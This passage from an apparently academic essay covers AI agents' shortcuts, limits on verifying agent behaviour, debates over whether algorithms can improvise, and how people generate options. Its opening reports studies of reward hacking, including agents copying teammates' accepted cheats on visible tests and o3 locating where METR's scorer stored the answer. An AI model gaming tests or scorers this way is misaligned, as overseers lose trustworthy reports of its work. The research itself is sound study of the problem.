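An agent that cheats may have worked out a new shortcut from its situation or repeated one described in its training data. That data probably contains many descriptions of cheating, including programmers' stories about rigged tests and research papers on reward hacking, so a shortcut that surprises the agent's designers may be familiar to the model.

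Learning systems can find exploits without examples. The simulated hide-and-seek players were not trained on text, yet they learned to ride on boxes. But this shows only that trial and error can produce such behaviour. Language models may also draw on examples of exploits in the text they were trained on.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied copying between agents in 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the instructions said that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had no teammate to copy. They could still have been copying something from their training. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

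Seeing a cheat can teach an agent a method, but it can also suggest that cheating is acceptable. Vaid separated these effects by changing only the label on the cheat. Nearly every agent copied the cheat when it was labelled "accepted". Most still copied it when it was labelled "rejected", but fewer did, so the difference came from the apparent approval. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had seen only an empty record. The earlier cheat could not have given the agents that saw it the answer to the new problem, but it could have taught them a general method or made them more willing to cheat.

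EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* tested more directly whether models can go beyond their examples. The researchers trained two open models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, on examples of exploits and then tested them on 13 types that the examples did not include. When a prompt asked the models to look for exploits, both found about 35% of them. Without this request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. Models that are equally good at finding exploits can therefore differ greatly in how often they use them. However, the models may have seen similar exploits in earlier training, so the 13 types were not necessarily new to them.

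Researchers could better test whether models copy shortcuts from their training text by training two models on the same text, but removing every description of a certain kind of shortcut from one model's copy. They would then train both models on the same tasks by reinforcement learning. If both came to use the shortcut equally often, copying could not be the main explanation. If only the model trained on the full text used it, copying would be much more likely. The experiment would be expensive for a large model, and the filter might miss descriptions in unfamiliar words.

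An easier test is to create loopholes that no training text could have described, for example by inventing a file format with its own rules. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) provides much of what this test needs. It plants loopholes in command-line tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one, and it varies how much the prompt reveals about them. If an agent given no hint used an invented loophole much more often than random attempts would, it must have worked out at least some of the details itself.

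o3 could still have taken the general idea from its training. Copying an answer instead of working it out is an old idea, but o3 had to discover where METR's scorer kept the answer. The existing evidence fits this mixture of borrowing and discovery better than pure invention or pure imitation. A long enough list of known shortcuts would be a good defence against agents that only repeated them, but the list will always be incomplete if agents can adapt a general idea to each new system.

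### Limits on outputs and limits on effects

Designers can guarantee some limits on an agent's actions without predicting what it will do. If the software around a model accepts three commands and rejects everything else, the agent cannot carry out a fourth, regardless of its training or what it has read. This guarantee holds only if the interface works as its designers believe. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access.

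Even a perfect interface limits only the agent's outputs. Suppose a customer service agent can look up an order, issue a refund, or send a message. To send a message, it must also write the text. If the text is 200 tokens long and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰⁰ possible messages, or about 10⁹⁴⁰. The designers can be certain that the agent will never send a message outside this set, but nobody could review more than a tiny fraction of the messages in it.

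The effect of a message depends on who reads it. An agent that cannot delete files can ask an employee to delete them, and the employee may agree. The possible effects of "send message" therefore include anything a reader might do in response, and a list of the agent's own actions does not cover those responses.

Reducing the number of messages does not solve this problem. The designers could replace free text with ten fixed sentences, one of which is "Your flight has been cancelled". This sentence is useful to a passenger whose flight has been cancelled, but it could make a passenger whose flight is about to leave miss it. The text is the same in both cases, so a filter that examines only the text cannot allow the first message and block the second. The filter would also need access to a correct flight schedule.

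Designers can limit some effects of an agent's output if they control what happens after it. For example, if the payment system rejects refunds above $50 and allows at most 100 a day, the agent can refund no more than $5,000 a day. Both limits are necessary, because a cap on each refund does not cap the total. Together they limit only the money paid out as refunds, which the designers thought to measure, and not the cost of bad advice in a message.

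### What Rice's theorem rules out

Agents that write code raise a further difficulty, because each program could do almost anything the interface permits. No checker that reads programs before they run can always determine correctly whether they will ever do something forbidden. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation, which concerns properties that depend on what a program computes rather than on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can determine correctly, for every program, whether that program has it.

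No perfect checker can exist because it would solve the halting problem, which Turing had shown to be impossible. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever send a message. To find out whether some program P ever finishes, we could write a new program that runs P with its messages switched off and then sends the message "done". The new program sends a message exactly when P finishes, so we could use the checker to determine whether P finishes, which no method can do for every P. Rice showed that the same kind of argument works for every property his theorem covers.

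The theorem applies only to a method that must handle every program, always finish and never be wrong, so people can still prove things about particular programs. Anyone who reads a program that adds two numbers, prints the result and stops can see why it will never send a message.

Designers can also restrict the system until a complete check is possible. Suppose the robot on 25 tiles has a fixed policy, so it makes the same move every time it is on the same tile, and its wheels never slip. Within 25 moves it must return to a tile it has already visited, and after that its path repeats. We can therefore find out whether it can ever enter a forbidden tile by following at most 25 moves from each of the 25 starting tiles, or 625 moves in all.

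Strictly speaking, every real computer is restricted in this way, because its memory is finite. But a program with only 1,000 bits of memory can be in about 10³⁰¹ states, too many to check one by one. A practical proof has to use regularities in the program to cover many states at once, and designers can make this easier by keeping the program simple.

A checker can also avoid Rice's limit by sometimes rejecting harmless programs. For example, it could approve only programs written in a small language that has no command for sending messages. The `area_shares` program, which reads tables and calculates percentages, could be written in such a language. This checker would be safe but sometimes inconvenient, because it would reject any program that contained a messaging command, even on a line that would never run.

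Another approach is to control the program while it runs. Software outside the program can hold each message and block it if the recipient's address isn't on an approved list. This works for every program the agent could write, as long as all messages have to pass through that software, because nobody has to predict whether the program will try to send one.

All these methods need a property that someone can state exactly. "Never send a message to an address outside the company" is exact enough to prove or enforce, but "never mislead a customer" is not, because whether a message misleads depends on the facts and on how the customer understands it. Designers can therefore prove that an agent will stay within a set of behaviours they have defined, but not that the set contains only behaviours they want.

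## New uses for ordinary objects: the argument that no algorithm can find them

Nobody can list everything a person might do with a screwdriver, or everything readers might do in response to an agent's messages. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, start from facts like these and argue that no algorithm can find new uses for objects the way living things do. If they are right, AI systems that run on digital computers will never have general intelligence, because they can never improvise. They define an algorithm as any process that a universal Turing machine, the idealized general-purpose computer, could run. This includes neural networks and the programs that control robots.

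The argument is about affordances, the uses and obstacles that things present to an agent with particular goals and abilities. A step affords climbing to someone who can lift their feet high enough, and a locked door is an obstacle to someone without the key.

### The argument

People make screwdrivers to turn screws, but a screwdriver can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can drive a car, hold wine bottles in its cylinders, weigh down papers or crack coconuts on one of its corners. From examples like these, Roli and colleagues argue roughly as follows:

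1. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, because they depend on agents' goals, abilities and circumstances, which keep changing.
2. Nobody can deduce one use from another. An engine block's use as a paperweight does not imply that it can crack coconuts.
3. An algorithm works by deduction within a predefined ontology, meaning the objects, properties and relations that its program and data represent. It can combine these in new ways but cannot add to them.
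4. To improvise with an object, an agent has to find a useful property that such an ontology neither contains nor implies.
5. An agent also needs goals of its own to tell which properties matter, and an algorithm wants nothing.
6. Algorithms therefore cannot improvise with objects as organisms do.

Roli and colleagues illustrate the limit with LEGO. Bricks with fixed shapes and fixed ways of joining allow a huge number of constructions, perhaps an unlimited number if the bricks never run out. They compare this to the possibilities open to a computer program. With sticky tape and a cutter, the bricks can have any shape and join anywhere, so nobody can define the components in advance. The researchers conclude that an algorithm can no longer deal with the possibilities.

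### Finding a use without a list

A system can produce new possibilities without a list of them. Suppose a grammar has one sentence, "It is raining", and a rule that puts "Ana says that" in front of any sentence. Applying the rule repeatedly produces an unlimited number of sentences.

Roli and colleagues could reply that a grammar defines its sentences, whereas nothing defines the uses of a screwdriver. But an algorithm can find members of a set even when no algorithm can list the whole set. Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no algorithm can list all the programs that run forever and no others, but a simple algorithm can print endless examples, such as "keep adding 1", "keep adding 2" and so on. People also find new uses for a screwdriver without being able to list them all.

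Roli and colleagues also compare their conclusion to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some questions about numbers undecided. They argue that any formal model of an organism will similarly leave out some of its behaviour, although people can always extend the model to include it. But their conclusion requires a behaviour that every model must leave out. That doesn't follow from each model leaving out some behaviour, just as every dictionary may leave out some word without there being a word that all dictionaries must leave out.

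### From paperweight to coconut

An engine block's use as a paperweight doesn't imply that it can crack coconuts, but both uses follow from more basic facts about the block, which is heavy and hard and has sharp corners. Roli and colleagues accept that a planning program could find the second use if it had a list of these properties, the fact that coconuts are breakable, and a rule that breakable things break when they hit a rigid, sharp corner.

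None of this information is specifically about using an engine block on a coconut. A program that stored facts about 1,000 objects and 1,000 tasks could check a million pairs, including many that nobody had considered. With a good physics simulator, it could also test a use without a separate rule for it. The lack of a deductive link between two uses is therefore a problem only for a program that stores the uses of objects but no more basic facts about them.

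The claim that algorithms work by deduction is also ambiguous. Each step of a program follows from its instructions and inputs, but the program's conclusions about the world need not follow logically from its evidence. A program that has recorded 1,000 black ravens can predict that the next one will be black, and it may be wrong. Roli and colleagues answer that such a program already has the categories "raven" and "black" and that induction alone cannot supply new ones. Their argument therefore depends on where an algorithm's categories come from.

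### Bricks, cutters and learned categories

A program that represents only whole bricks cannot represent half a brick. If it instead represents each brick as a block of 32 by 16 by 10 small cubes, any of which the cutter can remove, it can represent 2⁵¹²⁰ ways to cut one brick (about 10¹⁵⁴¹), including cutting it in half. This description still omits some facts, such as that plastic melts, and any finite description will omit something. But the omissions depend on the description, so the fact that each one is incomplete does not identify a use that every algorithm must miss.

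In *VLMgineer*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a program similar freedom. A model that handles text and images designed tools for a simulated robot arm by writing code that described their shapes, and planned the arm's movements. After each round, the system gave the model its best designs to change or combine. In a ball-gathering task, the balls bounced out of the first scoop, and later versions had guard rails.

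Across 12 tasks, these tools did better than tools that the same model made from three people's written descriptions. The people were a robotics researcher, a language model researcher and an undergraduate with no research experience, and they had five minutes per task. The machine had an advantage, because only its own designs went through rounds of improvement. Gao and colleagues tested the tools only in simulation.

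Neural networks also complicate the argument, because they form many of their categories during training. Roli and colleagues reply that the designers still define these categories implicitly when they choose the variables, the training set-up and the measure of success. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) goes further and counts every correlation that a model finds in its data as part of the model's "digital ontology". He argues that the data already contained these correlations, even if no person could have detected them.

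This makes "predefined" as broad as Samuel's "put in". By playing against itself, AlphaZero learned chess concepts that world champions had to study, and Jaeger's definition would count these as predefined too. An algorithm could then always stay within its ontology and still find things that nobody knew. A child's categories also come partly from what the child senses, so the definition separates children from machines only if they differ in some other way. Jaeger thinks they do, because living things make and maintain themselves, which gives them their own goals, while an algorithm's goals come from people.

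### A robot with a coconut

Roli and colleagues also consider whether a body and sensors would help. They imagine a robot that has to open coconuts and whose only tool is an engine block it uses as a paperweight. By moving at random, the robot might hit the block and register that it is hard and sharp. But it might also push the block to the left, and it could not determine which result was useful. If the solution took several steps, the robot could not detect that it was getting closer. They conclude that it could succeed only by luck.

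This argument concerns how long a search takes, not what it could find. Suppose the solution has four steps, and a random movement has a 1 in 100 chance of producing each step. With no sign of progress, the robot would get all four in a row about once in 100 million attempts. If it could recognize each successful step and continue from there, it would need only about 400 movements on average.

A robot looking for new uses for objects needs guidance, and a model trained on text can provide some, since it may already associate hard edges with cracking nuts. Roli and colleagues would not count finding such a use as a discovery if the program already contained it. But a person who cracks a coconut on an engine block usually knows beforehand that hard edges break shells, and we would still call that improvising.

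Layzell's evolved radio is a more direct counterexample. His search program represented only switch settings and scores, yet it found and kept circuits that picked up radio signals. It therefore used a property that its ontology neither contained nor implied. Roli and colleagues could point out that the program never identified the signals as signals and that Layzell supplied the measure of success, but neither fact changes this result. Pask's iron threads do not test the argument, because no algorithm controlled them.

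The argument works better for closed simulations. In Avida, a simulated world of evolving programs, the programs can feed on a new source only because the simulation's makers defined that source as food. Roli and colleagues use this to explain why such worlds tend to stop producing new kinds of complexity.

### Would the argument also apply to brains?

If a computer could reproduce everything a brain does, the argument would prove that people can't improvise either. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, avoid this conclusion by denying that brains compute. They point out that Church and Turing meant their theory of computation to describe a person calculating by rote, not the brain or the physical world. A computer can simulate a process that is not itself a computation. They add that physical processes do not obviously happen in discrete steps and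 are rarely deterministic in the way algorithms are.

A critic can accept all of this and still point out that, although a simulated storm makes nothing wet, a person can follow a simulated brain's suggestion to crack the coconut on the engine block. The conclusion about improvisation therefore depends on the stronger claim that no simulation could produce the same suggestions as a living brain. Roli and colleagues claim that algorithms cannot perform every behaviour of an organism, but they infer this from their argument about uses, so using it to support that argument would be circular.

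They see independent support in the work of the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who proved that a certain abstract diagram of a living system "has no largest model". But they acknowledge that programs may be able to model most of an organism's behaviours, and that other researchers have modelled Rosen's diagram in a program.

Roli and colleagues also take seriously the objection that no experiment may be able to distinguish a good enough mimic from a true agent, which could make their argument unimportant in practice. They reply that their account explains more than the alternative, including how organisms maintain and repair themselves. This may be a good reason to accept their account of living things, but a robot that only mimics improvisation can still open the coconut.

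### Wanting and relevance

A separate argument for this conclusion starts from the claim that an algorithm wants nothing. An organism has to keep itself alive, so some things are good or bad for it. Jaeger and colleagues say that organisms live in a "large world", where clues are scarce and ambiguous and few problems are well defined, while an algorithm exists in a "small world", where every problem is already well defined. They argue that an organism must first work out what is relevant, which they call relevance realization, and that an algorithm never faces this task.

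Wanting something may be necessary for choosing a goal, but it is less clearly necessary for finding the means, and the robot in the coconut example already has a goal. A plumber who doesn't care about a customer's ceiling can still plug a leak with a cork, a waxed rag and some tape. The plumber presumably wants to be paid, so this does not prove that something with no wants at all could improvise, but wanting to be paid is not how the plumber knows that a cork would fit the hole.

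Jaeger argues that an algorithm always acts on behalf of someone else. His argument concerns where an algorithm's goal comes from, and researchers can still measure how well it identifies what is relevant to a goal people give it. Such measurements matter because general arguments about what algorithms cannot do have a poor record. Roli and colleagues also held that mathematical discovery requires insight no algorithm can have, but OpenAI's models have since determined the exponent of matrix multiplication, which people had sought for decades.

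### Improvising on paper

Tian, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested improvisation with *MacGyver*, a set of 1,683 written problems. GPT-4 drafted each problem, then made it harder by ruling out an earlier solution and adding distracting objects. Human checkers judged 1,306 of the problems solvable. Of these, 82% required using an object in an unconventional way, such as a wine bottle as a rolling pin.

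Tian and colleagues gave 323 of the problems to 252 people in the UK and to seven language models. Each answer had to describe a solution or explain why there was none, and other people judged whether it was right. A randomly chosen human answer was right 65.1% of the time, compared with 35% to 42% for most of the models. GPT-4, one of the two best models, also did worse than people.

Much of GPT-4's disadvantage came from unsolvable problems, for which it usually proposed solutions anyway. In a comparison of several answers per problem, people were on average slightly worse than GPT-4 at producing workable solutions. The overall gap is therefore poor evidence that people were better at finding new uses.

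People and GPT-4 also had different strengths. To reheat pizza in a hotel room, people wrapped it in foil and ironed it, which was more efficient than GPT-4's plan to steam it with a kettle. GPT-4 suggested using garlic to protect flowers from aphids, a problem that people failed to solve. Among 200 of GPT-4's unworkable solutions, the most common fault (42.4%) was using a tool in a way that could not work, such as stapling tape onto broken glasses.

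These models are now old, but newer ones also do badly on a harder test. For *CreativityBench*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 divide about 3,800 household objects into parts and describe 157,000 uses for them. It then wrote about 14,000 tasks, each built around one of these uses, such as opening a sealed box with the rigid tip of a key. A model had to choose the right object and the right part from a written description of the scene.

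GPT-5.2 chose the right object in 52.1% of tasks, but the right object and part in only 18.2%. The best of the ten models, Qwen3-32B, got both right in 25.9%. Each scene had 3 to 12 other objects, and an object had about seven parts on average, so random choices would get both right about 1% to 4% of the time. The models did worst on rare uses, which are the most relevant to Roli and colleagues' argument.

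However, the low scores may partly reflect flaws in the answer key. GPT-5.2 wrote the key and then gave different answers more than 80% of the time, so some tasks may have had other reasonable solutions. Another language model compared the answers marked wrong with the key and strongly preferred the key, but it could see the notes justifying the key's choices. The main results compare models only with each other, so they do not show that people would do better.

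### Pictures and real robots

Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) also made a version with pictures, described in *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models*. The model sees a scene and has three permitted moves: inspect an object, inspect a part, or answer. On 333 tasks, the best model without special training scored 24.0%, and GPT-5.4 scored 19.2%. The main comparison is again between models.

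They then trained a model with 4 billion weights on examples of careful inspection and taught it to prefer sound reasoning to plausible mistakes. Its score rose from 15.6% to 41.7%, although the test shared no scenes, objects or parts with the training tasks. This suggests the model learned something general about finding uses. But the training and test tasks came from the same catalogue, so similar uses could have appeared in both.

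In *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning*, Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues (2026) tested proposed uses of objects on real robots. Their robot starts with a skill it has learned, such as pulling a puck towards itself with a toy hockey stick, and has to find a substitute for the stick. They contrast their system with the earlier RoboTool, which relied on people to supply information about the objects' positions and properties.

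A language model first suggests features that might matter, such as the length of the shaft or the angle of the tip. The system varies these one at a time in a simulator to see which affect success. It then looks for real objects with suitable values, such as a selfie stick or a walking cane. The other tasks were scooping sweets from a bowl and, for a four-legged robot, reaching a high shelf by stepping onto something.

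Akbulut and colleagues used real robots to establish which objects worked. Their system identified 90% of the suitable objects for pulling, 40% for scooping and 66.7% for reaching. GPT-5.2, given only a picture of the objects, identified 20% for pulling and none for scooping or reaching. An existing vision model matched the new system on reaching, but not on the other two tasks. The 22 people in the study only judged which features mattered, so there is no human score for choosing or using the tools.

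One weakness of the system fits Roli and colleagues' argument. If the language model never lists a relevant feature, the later stages cannot find it, and the model missed about 4% of relevant features. But the system can prompt the model for more features after a failure, and it recovered the tool's mass this way after the model had initially left it out. The simulator also gave the wrong result in 2 of 24 cases, mainly because it did not capture properties such as the flexibility of a toy shoe.

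### What a decisive test needs

In all these experiments, the models' training data may have included similar uses. Selfie sticks and milk crates are common objects, and people often write about using them for other things. A decisive test would need objects and uses that are absent from the training data.

For example, researchers could make rods from a new material that becomes stiff when wet, without describing this property anywhere. They could set a task that requires a stiff rod and provide water along with many other things. Before the test, they would check that the model could not guess the solution from the task alone. They would also have to test each proposed use physically, because a written solution can sound right and still fail, and a simulator contains only the properties its makers included.

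People and machines would need the same access to the objects and the same number of attempts, and a third group of trials would use random actions. If a solution takes three steps, with 20 possible actions at each, there are 8,000 possible sequences, and random actions would succeed within 50 attempts about 0.6% of the time. If a machine solved 30% of such tasks, luck would not be a plausible explanation. Roli and colleagues' account of the robot and the coconut implies that the machine should do no better than random actions.

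Both sides would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as predefined. If a machine discovered that the rods stiffen in water, Jaeger could still say that the machine's sensor data already contained this correlation. If that reply were always available, no experiment could count against the argument.

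## How people come up with options, and when an option is one's own

To argue that machines are worse than people at coming up with options, we need to know how people do it. Psychologists long paid little attention to this, because in most experiments on decision-making the researchers supply the options. In everyday life, people usually have to come up with their own. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, give the example of someone who has missed a train and has to think of ways to spend the time until the next one.

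Some psychologists define an option as a mental representation of an action that someone is considering but has not yet decided on. By this definition, visiting the Rijksmuseum tomorrow is an option for someone who does not know it will be closed, but visiting an open museum that never comes to mind is not. The everyday sense of "option" reverses both judgments, because it depends on what the person can actually do. Experiments on how options come to mind use something close to the psychologists' definition, because they study what people consider.

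### Dinner after dental surgery

Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021), in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, proposed that people estimate an action's value in two ways. One is a general estimate from past experience, such as "steak is good", which people already have in memory and can use with almost no effort. The other accounts for the present situation, such as a vegetarian guest, and takes time to work out. Morris and colleagues suggested that the general estimates largely determine which few actions come to mind, and that people then choose among those few by thinking about the situation.

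To separate the two estimates, the researchers asked 202 people to imagine they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, contained seeds or needed too much chewing. Participants had 30 seconds to choose a dinner to cook. They then listed up to eight dishes that had come to mind, including any they had rejected at once. Finally, they rated each dish from 1 to 7 on how much they generally liked it and on how well it suited the restrictions.

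The researchers analysed answers from 185 people. Of the dishes that came to mind, 66% scored above the midpoint for general liking and 13% below. For suitability, the figures were 49% and 33%, so people often thought of dishes they liked but could not eat. But of the dishes they chose, 85% scored above the midpoint for suitability and only 3% below.

People may know more dishes they like than dishes they dislike, which could explain part of this result. Morris and colleagues avoided this problem in other experiments by using the twelve months as the options. Participants first made 132 choices between pairs of months and learned that each month was worth between 1 and 12 points. They then had 25 seconds to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. The best answer is May. The researchers emphasized that the points were irrelevant to this task.

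Even so, months worth more points came to mind more often. In the first of these experiments, with 324 people, each extra point raised the odds by about 3%, so a 12-point month had about 1.4 times the odds of a 1-point month. The effect is small, but two further experiments also found it. Once people had thought of some months, the points had no detectable influence on which one they chose. In a larger experiment with 1,787 people, the effect appeared when months earned points but not when they took points away, so past value may matter less when all the options are bad.

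Morris and colleagues also asked people which dinner they would most or least want someone to cook for them. People looking for the worst dinner were over six times more likely to think of a dish they liked than people looking for the best dinner were to think of one they disliked. If people could search their memories equally well for good and bad dishes, the two mistakes should have been about equally common.

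Thinking first of what has worked before does not help in these tasks, which the researchers designed to separate past value from present value. In ordinary life, actions that worked before usually work again, and thinking of them first saves time. Morris and colleagues simulated a chooser with 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Evaluating an action for the present situation took one unit, and performing one took 25. A chooser who evaluated every action could act only once, while one who relied on past value alone could act 41 times but often chose badly. Evaluating the five actions with the best records before each choice would allow 34 actions. Whenever past value was an imperfect guide to present value, the chooser earned most by evaluating between 2 and 12 actions.

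AlphaGo similarly divided the work between its policy network and its search, but the search could eventually reach even the moves that the network rated least likely. Morris and colleagues found that people consider more options when they have more time, but this does not show whether people ever reach such unlikely ones.

### First ideas in sport

Players in team sports have to come up with options within seconds. In *Take The First*, Johnson and Raab (2003) showed 31 video clips of handball attacks to 85 male players aged 13 to 18 from clubs in Germany and Brazil. Each clip froze after about ten seconds, when a player in the middle of the court had the ball. Participants named the first action that came to mind, then any others that seemed suitable, and finally chose the best. Handball experts rated each option from 0 to 4.

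The players came up with 2.3 options per clip on average and chose their first idea in 60% of trials. Earlier ideas were better than later ones, and players whose search strategy produced fewer options made better final decisions. However, slow first ideas were better than quick ones, so some players may have silently compared several actions before naming one. *SMART-ER* reports that expert handball players in a later study abandoned their first option in about 40% of cases.

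Musculus, Ruggeri and colleagues (2017), in *The ecological rationality of children's option generation and decision making*, ran a similar experiment with 97 boys aged 6 to 13 at a professional football academy. Each boy watched 18 test scenes and had either 7.5 or 30 seconds to mark up to six possible actions on a tablet. The boys came up with 2.21 options on average and chose the first in 74% of cases. With less time, they came up with fewer options (1.84 instead of 2.59), but their first options and final choices were better.

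Musculus and colleagues compare the 74% with 45%, their figure for random choice among 2.21 options. This comparison exaggerates the preference for first ideas, because a boy who had only one idea had to choose it. Suppose a boy has one idea in half the scenes and three in the other half. Random choice would select his first idea 67% of the time, not the 50% implied by his average of two ideas. The quality ratings are better evidence. The boys' first ideas averaged 4.72 out of 10 and their final choices 4.45, so they would have done slightly better by always keeping their first idea.

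The ratings came from two coaches, who listed the good actions for each scene. An action scored zero unless both coaches had listed it, so even a brilliant pass would have scored zero if neither had thought of it. The experiment therefore measured how quickly boys came up with actions that coaches would recommend, and could not have detected one as original as move 37.

### How much comes from experience

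Raab and Gigerenzer (2015), in *The power of simplicity*, explain that experienced players can rely on their first ideas because experience orders their options, so the one most likely to succeed comes to mind first. Consistent with this, *Do the best players "take-the-first"?* reports that among 169 young footballers, the experts came up with fewer options than the near-experts and chose their first option more often.

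In familiar situations, then, people seem to draw many of their options from a stock they have learned and ranked through experience. The tasks favoured this result because they called for well-known dishes, ordinary passes or one of the twelve months, and none required an option that nobody had thought of before.

People do sometimes find such things, but usually by combining what they already know from experience. The people who suggested reheating pizza by wrapping it in foil and ironing it already knew about foil, irons and pizza. AlphaZero's queen sacrifice likewise combined ideas that chess players already had. Drawing on existing ideas therefore does not distinguish machines from people, though they may differ in how far they can go beyond those ideas and how much experience they need.

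### Decision theory starts with a list

Standard decision theory begins once the options are on the table. It takes as given a set of acts, a probability p(*s*) for each possible state of the world, and a value u(*a*, *s*) for the result of each act in each state. It then recommends the act with the highest expected value:

EU(*a*) = Σ p(*s*) × u(*a*, *s*)

A calculation that compares a given set of acts cannot add a new act to the set. *Conceptive Artificial Intelligence* (Kazakçı, 2014) discusses a general model of decision aids with six components. One is the set of alternatives, and the other five are used to describe, measure and compare them. If the set is empty, there is nothing to compare. A Markov decision process has the same limitation, because the designer has to supply the action set A(*s*).

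Theories of growing awareness deal with what happens when a person's list of possibilities gets longer. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that people who become aware of a new possibility should keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. Suppose a doctor thinks a drug will either cure a patient, with probability 0.6, or do nothing, with probability 0.4. She then learns that it could instead cause a rash, which had never occurred to her, and gives this a probability of 0.1. The other two must now share 0.9, so she multiplies each by 0.9 and gets 0.54 and 0.36, which keeps a cure 1.5 times as likely as no effect.

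This reverses the ordinary Bayesian update for ruling something out. If the doctor later learned that the patient could not get the rash, she would divide 0.54 and 0.36 by 0.9 and return to 0.6 and 0.4.

Karni and Vierø distinguish between learning of a new consequence, such as the rash, and learning of a new act, such as prescribing a second drug. In their model, a state specifies what every known act would lead to. When the doctor learns of the second drug, the old state "the first drug cures" splits into "both drugs cure" and "only the first drug cures". The 0.6 might become 0.45 and 0.15. The rule requires the two parts to add up to 0.6 but does not determine how large each one is, just as it did not determine the 0.1 for the rash.

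The rule also places few limits on what the doctor will do. Chambers and Hayashi (2018), in *Reverse Bayesianism: A Comment*, showed that new consequences can reverse a person's preferences between the available acts in any way, even if an observer knows how the person ranks all the consequences. Suppose a cure is worth 10 and no effect is worth 0, so the drug has an expected value of 6, and the doctor prefers it to a treatment with a certain value of 5. If the rash is worth −1, the drug's value falls to 5.3 and she still prefers it. If the rash is worth −20, the value falls to 3.4 and she switches. The rash is the worst result in both cases, so an observer who knew only her ranking could not predict her choice.

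A discovery can also rule out an old possibility. If the doctor learned that every patient the drug fails to cure gets the rash, the probability of "no effect" would fall from 0.4 to zero, and the old ratio would no longer hold. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalized the theory to allow for such cases.

All of this concerns how to take a new possibility into account once someone is aware of it. The doctor can follow the rule perfectly and still never think of the second drug.

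### Attempts to model the finding

Researchers in design theory, who study how people create things that do not yet exist, have tried to fill this gap. Le Masson, Hatchuel and colleagues (2019), in *Designing Decisions in the Unknown*, begin with a well-known dilemma about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. It can hit the pedestrians in front of it or crash into a wall and kill its passengers. Many people given this choice want a third option that is better than both. Le Masson and colleagues point out that decision theory helps identify biases in how people select an option, but leaves out what they call "generation bias", which affects the options people come up with.

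They also criticize earlier models that are presented as describing the discovery of new options but assume an ideal set that already contains them, with the decision maker starting from part of that set. The same objection applies to the model by Halpern and colleagues, in which an "explore" action reveals useful actions one by one. That model can show how long a search may take, but it includes all the discoverable actions from the start.

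Le Masson and colleagues instead model a stage before the decision, in which people work towards a better set of choices, and they distinguish four typical ways of doing so. In Kazakçı's more detailed account, a designer starts with a description of something that may not be possible, then revises it and looks for a way to build it, and either task can change the other. Leonardo da Vinci, for example, described a human-powered flying machine centuries before engineers built one.

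Kazakçı sketches a machine that would invent new kinds of object and then try to make them. He argues that genetic algorithms do only the second, since people define what the algorithm should produce. Voyager, the Minecraft agent, came closer to doing both because it also proposed its own tasks. It proposed making a copper sword, which was a new description of the kind Kazakçı has in mind, though the game has no way to make one.

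These models describe the form of the process better than they explain why it succeeds. Someone who knows that a designer revises a description step by step still does not know which revision to try next. Kazakçı notes that most theories of design do not attempt to explain how the creative steps happen.

### Four criteria for one move

Even if we knew exactly how a system found an option, we might still not know whether the option was its own. We could judge this by at least four criteria, which give different answers for AlphaGo's move 37.

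#### The designer cannot explain it

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, objected that Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, encourages programmers to rely on tricks. They proposed a test based on Lovelace's demand that a machine originate something. A machine passes under three conditions:

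1. It produces some output.
2. The output results from processes the machine can repeat, and not from a hardware fluke.
3. The machine's designer, or someone with the same knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the machine produced the output.

Move 37 meets the first two conditions, but whether it meets the third depends on what counts as an explanation. DeepMind can explain how AlphaGo searched and learned, and can give the probability that its network assigned to the move. If that counts as an explanation, AlphaGo fails the third condition, as does any system whose designers understand its learning method. If an explanation has to show why the network's particular weights favoured this move, AlphaGo probably passes. But then a large network would also pass when it made a dull move, since its designers can't explain that in such detail either.

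The test also makes originality depend on what the designer knows. Layzell could not have explained the steady output of some of his evolved circuits until he discovered that they were picking up signals from nearby computers. The circuits would have passed the test before his discovery and failed it afterwards, even though they had not changed. If the designer may investigate for as long as necessary, the circuits never passed, but then nobody could be sure that any machine had passed, because someone might find an explanation later. A careless programmer would also be more likely to build an "original" machine than a careful one who understood the same program.

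#### It is new to everyone

Almost any 37th move in a professional game of Go, even a blunder, is new in its position. A stricter criterion could require the idea behind the move to be new, but then we would have to decide how similar two ideas can be and still count as different.

It is possible to find something for oneself without being the first to find it. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner sequences that professionals already used, but their play had no influence on how the program found them. Likewise, a pupil who proves a well-known theorem without help has come up with a proof. Conversely, a list of 100 random digits is almost certainly new to everyone, but generating it does not count as having an idea.

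#### The system's own learning or evaluation explains it

By this criterion, whether an option is the system's own depends on why the system took it instead of another. Move 37 fits the criterion well, because AlphaGo's preference for it must have come mainly from its search and self-play, not from the human games. If a programmer had stored the same move in a table for use in that position, the programmer's choice would explain it, and the move would not be the program's own.

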